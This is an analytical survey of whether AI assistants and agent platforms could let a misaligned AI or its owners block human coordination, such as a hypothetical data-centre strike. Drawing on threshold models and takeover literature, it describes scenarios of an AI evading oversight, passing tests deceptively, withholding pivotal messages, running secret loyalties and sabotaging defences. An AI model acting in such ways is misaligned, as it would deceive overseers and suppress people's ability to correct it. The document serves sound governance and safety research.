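# AI assistants and agent platforms as possible chokepoints over human coordination

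## What coordination requires and where AI assistants enter it

People use AI assistants, which are general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to search, draft and sort messages, arrange meetings and increasingly to buy things. People who want to organise need to do much the same things. Researchers in AI safety and governance therefore ask whether a few assistants could become a chokepoint over people's ability to act together, and whether an AI system that controlled those assistants could use them to stop people resisting it. Some think the danger is the AI itself, some think it is the company or government behind it, and others expect assistants to make organising easier.

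### A stoppage at a data centre

In a hypothetical case, a hundred people work at a data centre that runs an AI system. Many of them distrust the system and are considering a strike to force the operator to shut it down. A technician who walks out alone will probably lose her job and change nothing, but if all hundred walk out, nobody will be left to replace failed hardware. To organise the strike, the workers have to find one another, exchange messages, agree on a time and collect a strike fund, and they may ask an AI assistant for help with all of it. The case is hardest when that assistant runs on the system they want to shut down.

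Coordination starts with a search, as when a worker asks an AI assistant whether colleagues elsewhere have raised the same worry, whether the staff have a forum, and what the law allows. The assistant receives her questions and, if she has an account, her name and history. She will notice if it refuses to answer, but if it answers fluently and leaves out the forum, she has no way to tell whether one exists.

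The sender's assistant may draft a message, and the recipient's may sort and summarise the inbox. Either assistant can see who is writing to whom. A summary can turn "I am stopping work on Tuesday" into "some staff have concerns about Tuesday", or the message can sit in a low-priority folder until Wednesday. Delay does more damage to messages like this than to search results, because they are tied to a date.

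Scheduling needs access to calendars, so an assistant that sets the time also learns who is free, who accepted and who hesitated. It could propose an hour when the night shift is asleep, or delay the arrangements with another round of suggestions. An assistant that handles the strike fund would also hold a more sensitive list, of the people who have committed money. It could decline to make a payment or hold it for review. Changing the amount would be harder to hide, since the worker can check the bank's own record.

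Little of this power is new. Search engines can already drop a result, email providers can misfile a message, and banks can freeze a transfer. But one assistant may now handle all four steps for the same worker, and can connect a question about labour law on Monday with a payment on Thursday.

### Common knowledge and thresholds

The stoppage is an instance of collective action, which is joint action that works only if enough people take part. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001), a study of how public ceremonies help people act together, distinguishes two obstacles to it. In a free-rider problem, each worker would rather keep her wages and leave the striking to others, however many join, and no amount of communication changes that. In a coordination problem, she is willing to join if enough others do. A real strike usually involves both problems to some degree. An assistant's control over information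 matters most for coordination, though Chwe points out that even punishing free riders takes some prior coordination among the punishers.

In a coordination problem, people need to receive the message and know that the others have received it too. Suppose all hundred workers read that the stoppage begins on Tuesday at six. Each will walk out only if she expects the others to, so she needs to know that they have read it. They are in the same position, so she also needs to know that they know she has read it. The same reasoning applies at each further level, so the workers need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chwe credits the philosopher David Lewis with first making the argument explicit and Robert Aumann with the mathematics. A meeting in the canteen creates every level of this knowledge at once, because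 everyone there can see everyone else listening.

Common knowledge is easily lost. People copied on an email can see who else received it, but if everyone is blind-copied, nobody can. An assistant that gives each worker a private summary of her inbox, without the list of recipients, in effect turns ordinary copies into blind ones. Every worker is still correctly informed, but they are less able to act together because none of them knows who else got the message. Chwe describes governments exploiting the same kind of uncertainty. When Egypt tried to raise the long-fixed price of bread in 1977, major riots followed. Later the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and mixed in cheaper flour. Anyone could notice that her own loaf had shrunk, but she could not be sure how many others had noticed.

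*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents the standard model of how such actions spread, based on how many others each person needs to see join first. A person's threshold is the number or share of the group that must have joined before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for her. Granovetter lists strikes as one application. Being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially for teachers without tenure, so they should have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

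Give the hundred workers thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The worker at 0 walks out whatever the others do. The worker at 1 sees one person out and follows, which makes two and brings out the worker at 2, until all hundred have left. In general, if r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the action comes to rest where F(r) = r. Now suppose that the second worker, the one with threshold 1, never learns that the first has gone. As far as she can tell nobody has moved, so she stays. The third worker needs to see two people out and sees one. Everyone else is waiting for more than that, and the stoppage ends with a single striker. Granovetter reached the same result by changing the crowd instead of the information, replacing the person at threshold 1 with another at threshold 2. By any usual description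 the two crowds are the same, but one produces a hundred rioters and the other produces one.

Someone who wanted to prevent the stoppage could do it by withholding one message, but it has to be the right one. Keeping the news from the worker with threshold 60 would still leave sixty people outside the gates. The obstructor has to know who is close to joining, so blocking works much better after a period of watching the workers.

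The example's result depends largely on the even spread of thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the exact condition for everyone to join: at every level of participation L short of the whole group, the number of people with thresholds of L or lower must be greater than L. With thresholds from 0 to 99, that number is always L + 1, so the condition holds with nobody to spare. In a slightly different group, ten workers will walk out unprompted and the other ninety have thresholds from 1 to 90, which raises the margin to ten. Cutting off one worker then removes only that worker from the stoppage, and stalling it would require cutting off ten well-chosen workers. Macy and Evtushenko call the uniform distribution empirically implausible and keep it only as an illustration.

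They also dropped the assumption that people act exactly at their thresholds. In their simulations, a worker close to her threshold may act early or hold back. With only a little of this randomness, the extreme sensitivity to one missing person largely disappeared, because someone else acted early and filled the gap. With other distributions of thresholds, a small change can still have a large effect. Granovetter took a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 and varied only the spread. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, around six people end up joining, but just above that, nearly everyone does. A group is easy to tip only if it is close to such a jump, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the data-centre workers are.

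The other assumption is that the workers have a single source of information. In the basic model everyone responds to the same running total. Granovetter relaxed this by counting friends double. Someone who needs to see half of a crowd of a hundred move, and sees only 48, will still go if 15 of her 20 friends are among them, because to her the share looks like 52.5 per cent. But when Granovetter simulated the evenly spread crowd with such ties added, the most common result under most settings was one rioter, because the ties disrupted the sequence of people joining as easily as an obstructor would. Conversation helps more. *Structure and strategy in collective action* (Chwe 1999) reports that the sensitivity to the first few movers depends heavily on the assumption that people watch one another but never talk back and forth. A shift that eats together is a fair example of a clique, a small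 group in which everybody is linked to everybody else. An earlier version of the paper, under the same title (Chwe 1996), found that cliques produce the common knowledge that collective action needs.

So a small interference can be enough to keep a group from acting when the group is finely balanced, its members mostly watch instead of talking, and they all get their information from the same channel. Such groups also fail without interference. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of a hundred form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, nobody or only one person will join in just over half of them. The absence of a stoppage is therefore weak evidence that anyone obstructed it.

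### What makes a chokepoint

Political scientists have developed the idea of a chokepoint most fully for trade and finance. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that newcomers to global networks tend to connect to whatever is already well connected, so most traffic soon runs through a few hubs. Whoever has authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. That authority can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

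Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States, when its allies agreed, could use it both to monitor others and to cut them off. On the internet, American agencies could collect enormous amounts of data from the companies and cables on US territory, but the United States lacked the domestic institutions to order other countries cut off. International oil markets offer neither power in this form, because they have too many buyers and sellers for any single point to control them.

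This account implies three conditions for a chokepoint: the traffic has to pass through it, few actors have to control it, and the substitutes have to be slow or costly. The first condition looks doubtful for the hundred workers, since they share a building and can talk in the car park. It seems much more likely to hold for ten thousand technicians at forty sites who have never met. Whether a substitute is too slow also depends on the deadline. If switching to another messaging service takes two days, it would inconvenience workers who plan to walk out next month but come too late for workers who have to act tomorrow morning.

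Openly using a chokepoint also weakens it over time. Farrell and Newman expect users to stay with a hub only while leaving would be worse for them, and they describe Russia and China looking for alternatives after Western threats and sanctions showed them how exposed they were. An assistant that refused to discuss strikes would likewise show the workers how exposed they were. They would learn this much more slowly, if at all, from an assistant that watched them, caused delays or left things out.

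### From assistant to agent

An assistant that answers questions affects what the workers know, and if it can also send messages, make bookings and pay, it affects what they do too. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which reply from what they learned in training; answer engines, which also search the live web; and task-executing agents, which act on other companies' services for the user. Here, "AI agent" means the third kind, and "delegation" means giving it a task the user would otherwise do. In August 2026, Rondina and colleagues judged that deployment of such agents was still at an early stage and that most of the available evidence concerned chatbots and answer engines. Much of the analysis of obstruction in scheduling and payments is therefore extrapolated from search and conversation.

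Suppose a worker tells her phone to send fifty pounds to the strike fund. The request passes through several layers, often under different owners:

| Layer | What it does with the request | How it could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Device and operating system | Takes in her words and decides which apps may reach her data | Deny the app access to contacts or payments |
| App | Adds the company's instructions, her history and a list of available tools | Filter the request or leave out the payment tool |
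| Model | Interprets the request and chooses an action | Refuse, misread or choose another action |
| Protocol connection | Carries the action to the outside service in a standard format | A gateway on the route rejects the call |
| Service | Carries out the payment | The bank declines or delays it |

A block at any layer stops this payment, but a layer is a chokepoint only if she has no ready replacement for it. The chokepoint need not be the model, since she may find it easier to change her assistant than her phone or her bank. A company that supplies the operating system, the app and the model can also block several alternatives at once.

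Two open standards now do much of the connecting. One, the Model Context Protocol, links an AI application to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation about a year later. SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026) describes the foundation, an industry body, as backed by Anthropic, OpenAI and other large firms. Under the protocol, a service lists its tools by name. The application calls one by sending its name and the details of the request, and the service returns a result. The maintainers' example calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". For the strike fund, the call would need a payment tool, an amount and an account.

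The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol requires every call sent over the web to also carry the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Gateways, the programs that an organisation's traffic passes through, can then route or authorise calls without opening them. Engineers wanted this for speed and reliability, but it also lets whoever runs the gateway, such as an employer, block all calls to a messaging tool by name without reading any messages. The same version helps users by giving services a simpler way to pause during a call and ask them to confirm.

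Agent2Agent, which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send that agent tasks, and the Agentic AI Foundation explains that no human has to broker the handoff. Two workers' agents could agree on the hour of the stoppage this way while both workers slept. The foundation also points out that the protocol does not describe what another company's agent does internally. If a colleague's agent replies that the colleague is busy on Tuesday, the worker's agent does not learn how the other agent reached that answer.

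Anyone may write software that uses either protocol, and common standards can make it easier to replace one company's product with another's. The power to block lies with those who run the apps, gateways and services that the standards connect, not with the standards themselves.

### Use, control and misuse

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first, that people use assistants widely, is a matter of counting, and the counts are large. The main software kits for the Model Context Protocol alone are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support Agent2Agent. Downloads count how often developers and their machines fetch the software, and a supporting organisation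 may have few users, so neither figure shows how many people rely on agents to reach one another.

Whether assistants are a chokepoint depends on what alternatives people have. All hundred workers could use the same assistant every day and still organise the stoppage over lunch. Market shares help show how few actors control the assistants, but not whether people have to coordinate through them or how hard it would be to avoid them. People might also depend on assistants for only some steps. For example, the workers could talk face to face but have no way to move money except through an agent.

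A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would have to meet further conditions to use the chokepoint for its own ends. It would have to recognise the stoppage from fragments spread over many separate conversations and act on them consistently, without the company that runs it or the workers noticing in time. Farrell and Newman, writing about states, argue that the United States sat at the centre of both SWIFT and the internet but could cut others off only from SWIFT. Similarly, a model that reads every message the workers send could monitor them, but whether it could also block their coordination depends on the permissions, filters and logs around it, and on whether the second worker has some other way of hearing that the first has walked out.

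## The view that assistants could let a misaligned AI prevent resistance

The hundred data-centre workers can still talk in the car park. On the most pessimistic view of AI assistants, people will gradually lose alternatives like that one, and a misaligned AI could then keep them from resisting it without using force. The argument has four premises:

1. People hand over more and more of their dealings with one another to assistants and agents.
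2. Other ways of reaching people decline, and so do the skills for using them.
3. One misaligned AI, or several that cooperate, comes to control the assistants and agents.
4. People can resist such an AI only if they coordinate.

If all four are true, the AI can prevent resistance by preventing coordination. It would not have to persuade anyone that it was safe. All hundred workers could distrust it and still turn up for work on Tuesday, because each thought she was the only one who distrusted it.

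The argument is easier to find in parts than as a whole. Writers on slow social change mostly defend the claims about delegation and the decline of alternatives. Writers on AI takeover defend the claim that misaligned systems could gain control, but in most of their scenarios the AI then wins by means other than using assistants to prevent resistance.

### The case for each premise

Delegation can spread even among people who dislike it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point to network effects that make staying out harder as more of social life runs through AI systems. They suggest that some parts of culture may eventually be accessible only through AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. At the data centre, a worker who prefers to phone people might find that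 her colleagues let their agents screen all calls.

The alternatives could then fall out of use for ordinary reasons. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which speeds up the replacement. They are discussing paid work, but a union could reason the same way. If agents will soon phone its members for it, the union has less reason to train shop stewards. After some years, workers could still meet in the car park, but none of them would have organised a meeting without an agent.

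Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains how a misaligned AI could end up in companies' products without seizing anything. Developers have little reason to release a system that obviously misbehaves, so a capable system with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well in tests in order to be released and gain influence. Good test results would then reveal little about its goals, and competition would push companies to put it into their products anyway. Carlsmith adds that copies of one system may coordinate much better than human groups do, and that even systems with fairly different goals might work together against people. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a small group of people could use AI systems to seize power, whereas in Carlsmith's argument the AI acts for itself.

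Strikes and boycotts plausibly need coordination, and withholding one message can sometimes stall a finely balanced group. But other kinds of resistance need little or no coordination. An engineer with access to the power supply may need nobody's help, and a company board needs only a majority of the people in a room. An AI that might still be vulnerable to shutdown would have to deal with such people first, and they are among those who can most easily talk in person.

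### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have. They attribute this partly to deliberate control, through votes, strikes, boycotts and everyday purchases, but more to these systems' dependence on people. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have had a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

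AI could end governments' dependence on people's labour. Workers have received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. If that money went to the owners of AI systems instead, governments would tax those owners, and if AI systems also did the policing, governments would lose little by neglecting everyone else. This could happen without anyone planning it. In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which the first firms and politicians to adopt AI do well, which encourages their rivals to follow. Later in the scenario, a company's share price falls when its board overrules its AI systems.

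Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people would notice and coordinate to stop it. First, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, so workers may no longer be able to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Second, AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture, which might make coordination harder. They make this second point cautiously and say little about how it would work, but their account of personalised culture suggests one way. If an AI system selects and interprets the news separately for each person, people can no longer assume that their neighbours have seen what they have seen. This is the same loss of common knowledge that private inbox summaries would cause at the data centre, but across a whole country.

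They also argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Trading systems could make money and campaign systems could win votes, as instructed, and people could still lose influence, because competition between firms and between states drives the process. Some remedies only move the problem. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state, which would no longer depend on them.

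The strike could also fail without anyone obstructing it. Even if the assistants were entirely loyal and the message reached all hundred workers, robots could do the workers' job of replacing failed hardware. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage in this way as AI provides alternatives to their members' labour.

*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore gives good reasons to take the premises about delegation and declining alternatives seriously, though its evidence is mostly historical analogy. It does not support the premise that a misaligned AI would control the intermediaries, since its central argument is that people could lose power without any coordinated attempt to take it. 80,000 Hours calls its profile of the problem exploratory and says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are.

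### What Karnofsky's argument supports

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would act together against people and asks only whether they would succeed. He concludes that they could, even if each system were no more capable than a skilled person working remotely.

The argument depends on how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky calculates from one set of published estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, recruit human allies and acquire property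 where nobody could switch them off. They would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a civil war.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His essay sets aside subtle manipulation and making people less informed. It therefore supports only part of the argument about assistants, namely that misaligned systems would be extremely dangerous if they cooperated, and not the conclusion that they could win without force.

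The essay comes closest to that conclusion when Karnofsky says, more than once, that the AI systems would be harder to stop if the ones people were using for help had joined them. That help includes cybersecurity, but Karnofsky does not discuss assistants that carry messages between people. The comparison with rebels also shows that the AI systems would have a coordination problem of their own if each waited until enough others were ready to act. Developers who watch the systems' communications might be able to disrupt that coordination.

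### Control of coordination in takeover scenarios

A few authors name communication or coordination as a route to takeover, mostly in passing. Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could help a misaligned AI gain power, including hacking, money, computing power and secrecy. Under social influence, Carlsmith mentions weakening human institutions, for example by compromising "mechanisms of coordination and information-sharing", but does not develop the idea. Carlsmith also thinks it far from certain that an AI seeking power would succeed, since people may detect early attempts and respond with recalls, laws and even bans.

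Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more direct but just as brief. The cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist quotes him naming three ways an AI takeover could happen: it hacks computers, it creates a plague, or "it convinces us to distrust each other". Distrust would hinder collective action, but an AI could spread it through social media without controlling anyone's assistant.

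TakeoverBench, a website that collects takeover narratives, has separate entries for *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* and *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*. The argument about assistants would need to combine the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, lists information disorder and concentration of power among the harms, but warns against treating evidence of a harmful mechanism as evidence of a permanent catastrophe. By that standard, an assistant that delayed a strike message would be evidence that obstruction is possible, but very weak evidence that an AI could use obstruction to take control permanently.

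The most detailed treatment is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In one of its two endings, a company called OpenBrain builds a misaligned system, Agent-5, and senior American officials come to rely on it, consulting it for hours every day. Agent-5 works out from the company's emails and chat messages what evidence would alarm its oversight committee, and makes sure none appears. It also tells one politician what another wants and suggests a deal. A few people warn that it plays down options that would harm its interests, but their evidence is circumstantial and others dismiss them.

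This is close to the argument about assistants, except that the intermediary serves a small elite. Agent-5 wins mainly by being useful and persuasive, and the scenario never shows it blocking messages between people who want to organise. Organised resistance gets quite far. Before Agent-5 exists, a whistleblower leaks a warning about its predecessor, the public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas and the government sets up the oversight committee. The committee then votes 6–4 to keep using the system. People had coordinated well enough to get a decision, and it would have gone the other way if two members had switched sides. The AI also uses violence to complete its victory, killing almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

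Force is even more central in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), where the AI neutralises resistance by using fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, and then releases engineered diseases. In both scenarios the AI hides its intentions and misleads people, but neither relies on the AI controlling ordinary people's assistants to stop them organising.

### A stronger AI would not need this route

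Karnofsky's argument also supports an objection to the view about assistants. AI systems that could defeat the combined forces of the whole world could defeat people who had coordinated perfectly, so it would hardly matter who carried the messages. This objection accepts that resistance needs coordination but denies that coordination would be enough. The researcher Abram Demski makes a related point in the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answers Buterin's critique of it. Demski expects a superintelligence to find a better method than any people can specify in advance.

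The best reply is that an AI may become dangerous well before it can survive open opposition, and until then it would have to avoid provoking any. In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in late 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works through existing institutions instead. As long as people can still shut an AI down, their ability to agree to do so matters a great deal.

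This reply saves the argument but makes it much narrower. It requires an AI that humans could still shut down, that can interfere in a great many conversations undetected, and that people already depend on. AI 2027 gives the public access to Agent-5 only in 2028, after what it calls probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The assistants that matter in that scenario are the ones officials use. Ordinary assistants would matter more in a longer transition. Even then, the AI would be taking a serious risk, because discovery could lead to the shutdown it was trying to avoid. So the objection is strong unless obstruction can stay hidden for a long time.

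### Aligned assistants would warn people

Another objection to the premise that misaligned AI controls the intermediaries is that some assistants might remain aligned and could tell their users what was happening. Among the arguments against its own concern, 80,000 Hours lists a version of this one, that if people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced AI may help them through this risk by default. Buterin wants to make such help more likely by giving individuals AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. In the evenly spread group, a single honest assistant could restart the stoppage by telling the second worker that the first has walked out.

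Kokotajlo replies that in the ending where Agent-5 wins, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A small company might work it out in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's systems might sabotage the company through regulation and distractions. Demski adds that people would be relying on AI to build their defences while all the best AI systems belonged to one coalition, which could build poor defences.

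Tom Davidson, another participant, thinks this kind of sabotage could reveal that the AI is misaligned. A developer could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for their own fifty, and check whether the AI had left out any good ideas. Kokotajlo doubts this would settle the matter. He thinks some employees would conclude the AI was hostile, but others would think it was behaving reasonably, if not quite as they would like, and those who were suspicious could not win enough support. Lukas Finnveden answers that the effect depends largely on who is suspicious. A few non-profits would have little influence on a company like OpenAI, but most of civil society and the US government together would have a substantial influence.

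Kokotajlo's reply implies that warnings can fail even when everyone receives them, because people disagree about what the warnings mean. An honest assistant might not help much then, because it can report that a colleague's agent never replied but usually can't explain why.

An assistant outside the misaligned AI's control might also fail to give a warning. Beth Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that training on customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. And an assistant that cares only about its own user might discourage her from acting. If a worker asks whether she should be the first to walk out, an honest assistant would say that she will probably lose her job. If a hundred workers got that answer from their loyal assistants, it could prevent a strike they all wanted. To help, the assistants would need everyone's permission to find out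 whether the other workers were willing to strike and to tell their users.

Still, the objection seriously weakens the claim that an AI could prevent resistance altogether, since that would require nearly every assistant to take part or stay silent. Whether this could happen depends partly on how many independent developers there are and whether their systems would cooperate. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Kokotajlo says that having several American companies within three months of the frontier would be grounds for more optimism, but only if at least one had an aligned system, and he expects that aligning it would delay that company by more than three months.

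### People would meet in person

People who notice that an assistant is obstructing them can stop using it and meet in person. This objection to the premise that alternatives decline seems decisive for small groups. The workers only need to agree on a date and time, which they can do in one meeting in the canteen without replacing everything their assistants do.

It is less convincing for the ten thousand technicians at forty sites, who might need AI agents to book and pay for their travel. Forty delegates could carry a plan between the sites, but only if people at each site had already noticed that something was wrong, and quiet obstruction would make that less likely.

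Kulveit and colleagues describe a state whose AI-run security forces predict unrest and shut it down before it has any effect. Such a state could stop even the meetings, but it would need police, drones or locked doors to do so. Relying on this reply therefore means giving up the claim that the AI can prevent resistance without force. Defending that claim requires showing that people would depend on assistants too heavily to organise without them, or would not realise in time that they needed to.

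## The view that the danger is the company or government behind the assistant

An assistant could bury the strike message without having goals of its own. The company behind it might want to keep the data centre's operator as a customer, or a government might have asked for the site to stay open. On this view, people will abuse control over assistants before any AI does, and an obedient AI will serve them best. Most people who hold this view work in competition law, political philosophy or the study of coups, and few of them write about strikes.

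### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) classifies AI agents by whom they serve. A platform agent is designed to serve the company that controls it, which runs or hopes to run a platform such as a search engine or a shop. An agent advocate serves only its user, and could run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. Most agents will fall between the two. The first successful ones will probably be close to the platform end, because platform companies already have the users and the data, and have billions in AI investment to recover.

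Some platforms already interfere with communication. eBay, for example, detects and prohibits users' attempts to share contact details, which keeps their dealings on the site. A platform agent would extend this kind of control to everything a person does through it.

Kapoor and colleagues expect more harmful surveillance as a result. Today's recommendation systems rely on statistics about billions of people and usually have little effect on any one of them. An agent that had handled a worker's mail and purchases for years would hold a detailed record of her, which the company could use to influence her. The record would also make it harder for her to switch to a competitor, whose agent would start without it. Companies could also design their agents to work best with one another. If the data-centre workers' agents arranged meetings smoothly only with agents from the same company, a worker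 who switched would be harder to invite than the others.

The part of their argument closest to the stoppage is that a company could enforce any rule it liked, legitimate or not, with the methods developers already use to train models to refuse some requests. Determined users can often get around this training, but it constrains most people. An agent could also block an action before it happens, whereas a platform usually removes a post only after some people have read it.

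They propose three remedies:

- **Public access to computing power and models.** An advocate that runs on a platform company's model depends on that company's goodwill, so governments should support capable models that no platform owns.
- **Open interoperability and safety standards.** Agents from different makers could then communicate. Credentials would show who is responsible for each agent, and clearing houses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.
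- **Market regulation.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking users' own agents and make sure that users could take their data elsewhere.

The clearing houses in this plan could themselves become chokepoints, because agents' transactions would have to pass through them. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that clearing houses would become new platforms, since platforms bundle many functions and a clearing house would have only one. But SWIFT became a chokepoint even though it does little except carry banks' messages.

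Kapoor and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet guarantee an agent's loyalty to its user, and that a firm selling advocates might later turn them into platform agents. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) adds that if an agent built for users became a proprietary gatekeeper, it would just replace one bottleneck with another. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) report that platforms block or degrade users' agents, often in secret, and have sued some developers. Pattison and colleagues think permission now limits agents more than ability does.

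### What agents change in democratic communication

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) expect agents to become "universal intermediaries" for everything people do online. They count freedom of speech and association as part of democracy, along with people's collective control over the terms on which they live together. If a few companies set the rules for most communication, people lose some of that control even while elections continue.

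Older bots were easy to expose, but an agent can post a false claim in a public forum and then defend it with arguments and sources. People who cannot tell whether they are talking to a person may leave these forums. That would matter most to the technicians at forty sites.

Agents could also make it easier to manipulate people individually. Lazar and Cuéllar cite research showing that even closely targeted advertising changes few minds, and suggest that manipulation through a relationship would work better. Someone could buy the company behind an AI companion that people already trusted and quietly use the companion to influence them. Nobody yet knows how well this would work, though early evidence suggests that people become very attached to companions.

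A government would mainly want agents for surveillance. Agents could search the recordings and data that a state already collects, pick out individuals and act against them. If a strike were finely balanced, this would help a government that wanted to stop it find the few people whose participation would decide the outcome. Agents running a bureaucracy would also carry out orders that human officials might refuse.

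Lazar and Cuéllar identify hazards without estimating how likely they are. They point out that AI-generated content, which many people expected to bring down democracies, has so far proved more or less irrelevant. They describe the market for agents in 2025 as open and competitive, but doubt it will stay that way without deliberate support.

### Three risk factors for coups

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The report is mainly about armies and governments, but each factor could also apply to an assistant that millions of people use to communicate.

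A leader with a loyal AI workforce would not need other people's cooperation. Today, a chief executive who wanted an assistant to bury messages about strikes would need engineers to build the filter, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. If obedient AI systems did the engineering, the executive could give the order without any other person knowing.

A secretly loyal assistant would appear to serve everyone while favouring one person or group. It might help with tax returns, and even with strikes elsewhere, but become vague or slow when workers organised against its favoured executive. Forethought expects such loyalties to spread, because an executive could order one generation of AI systems to build the same loyalty into the next. The loyalties may also be hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports low detection rates in the first test models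 built to have them.

Exclusive access would give a few people much more capable AI than everyone else. The owner of the assistant could use a powerful model to identify which workers were wavering, while the workers made their plans with a weaker one. If the weaker model was also secretly loyal to the owner, it could deliberately give the workers bad advice.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone that their coup has broad support in the armed forces and is already settled. An officer who would have resisted alongside others now expects to be alone. An assistant could similarly stop a strike by telling each worker that the others had backed out, though workers who could talk in person would soon discover the lie.

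In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all three factors depended on AI much more advanced than existed then. A company can obstruct an assistant's users by filtering their messages, which doesn't require superhuman AI, but this achieves much less than a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* discusses interference with people's ability to understand events and coordinate, and concludes that it probably would not produce extreme concentration on its own. It could still make a power grab easier. Assistants might also come to favour their makers without anyone intending it, if nobody checks what their training rewards.

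### Why a few agents could dominate

Companies have this kind of power only if users have few alternatives. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, argue that the market for agents that buy and sell for people will tend to concentrate because larger agents have more bargaining power. If a million people let one agent do their shopping, it can threaten to take all their business elsewhere, so shops offer it better terms. Those terms attract more users, which strengthens its position further. New users therefore join the largest agents, much as newcomers join the existing hubs in trade and finance. Smaller agents can lose out even if their technology is just as good.

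Competition law could easily miss an agent's power over retailers. An agent that represents a quarter of a retailer's customers falls well below the usual threshold for monopoly rules, yet the retailer may have to accept its terms. Another agent might represent 20 per cent of flashlight buyers, 15 per cent of tomato buyers and 10 per cent of mug buyers. Its share of each market is small, but a shop that sells all three products has to negotiate over all those customers at once.

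Consumers use the same power when they organise a boycott. With AI agents, the provider would hold that power, and could shift its users' spending without their knowing they were part of a coordinated action. It could also refuse to support a boycott that its users wanted.

Agranat and Gal would limit how much buying or selling power any one agent could combine, and would make it easier for new companies to enter the market. They admit that such limits would be hard to enforce, and that large agents could help buyers against dominant sellers. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much better a large agent's terms would be. Their argument is also about trade, and representing more shoppers does not make an agent better at delivering messages. Concentration in trade would extend to communication only if people used the same agent for both, which Kapoor and colleagues expect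 them to do. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, questions the assumption that AI markets will develop as earlier platforms did.

### Assistant neutrality

Another approach is to let some assistants become large but restrict how their owners can use them. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls her version "assistant neutrality". In 2025 a US court restricted Google's exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser and assistants, but did not address how assistants put their answers together. Srinivasan thinks control now depends on which assistant responds when someone presses a button or speaks to a phone, and on what the answer includes.

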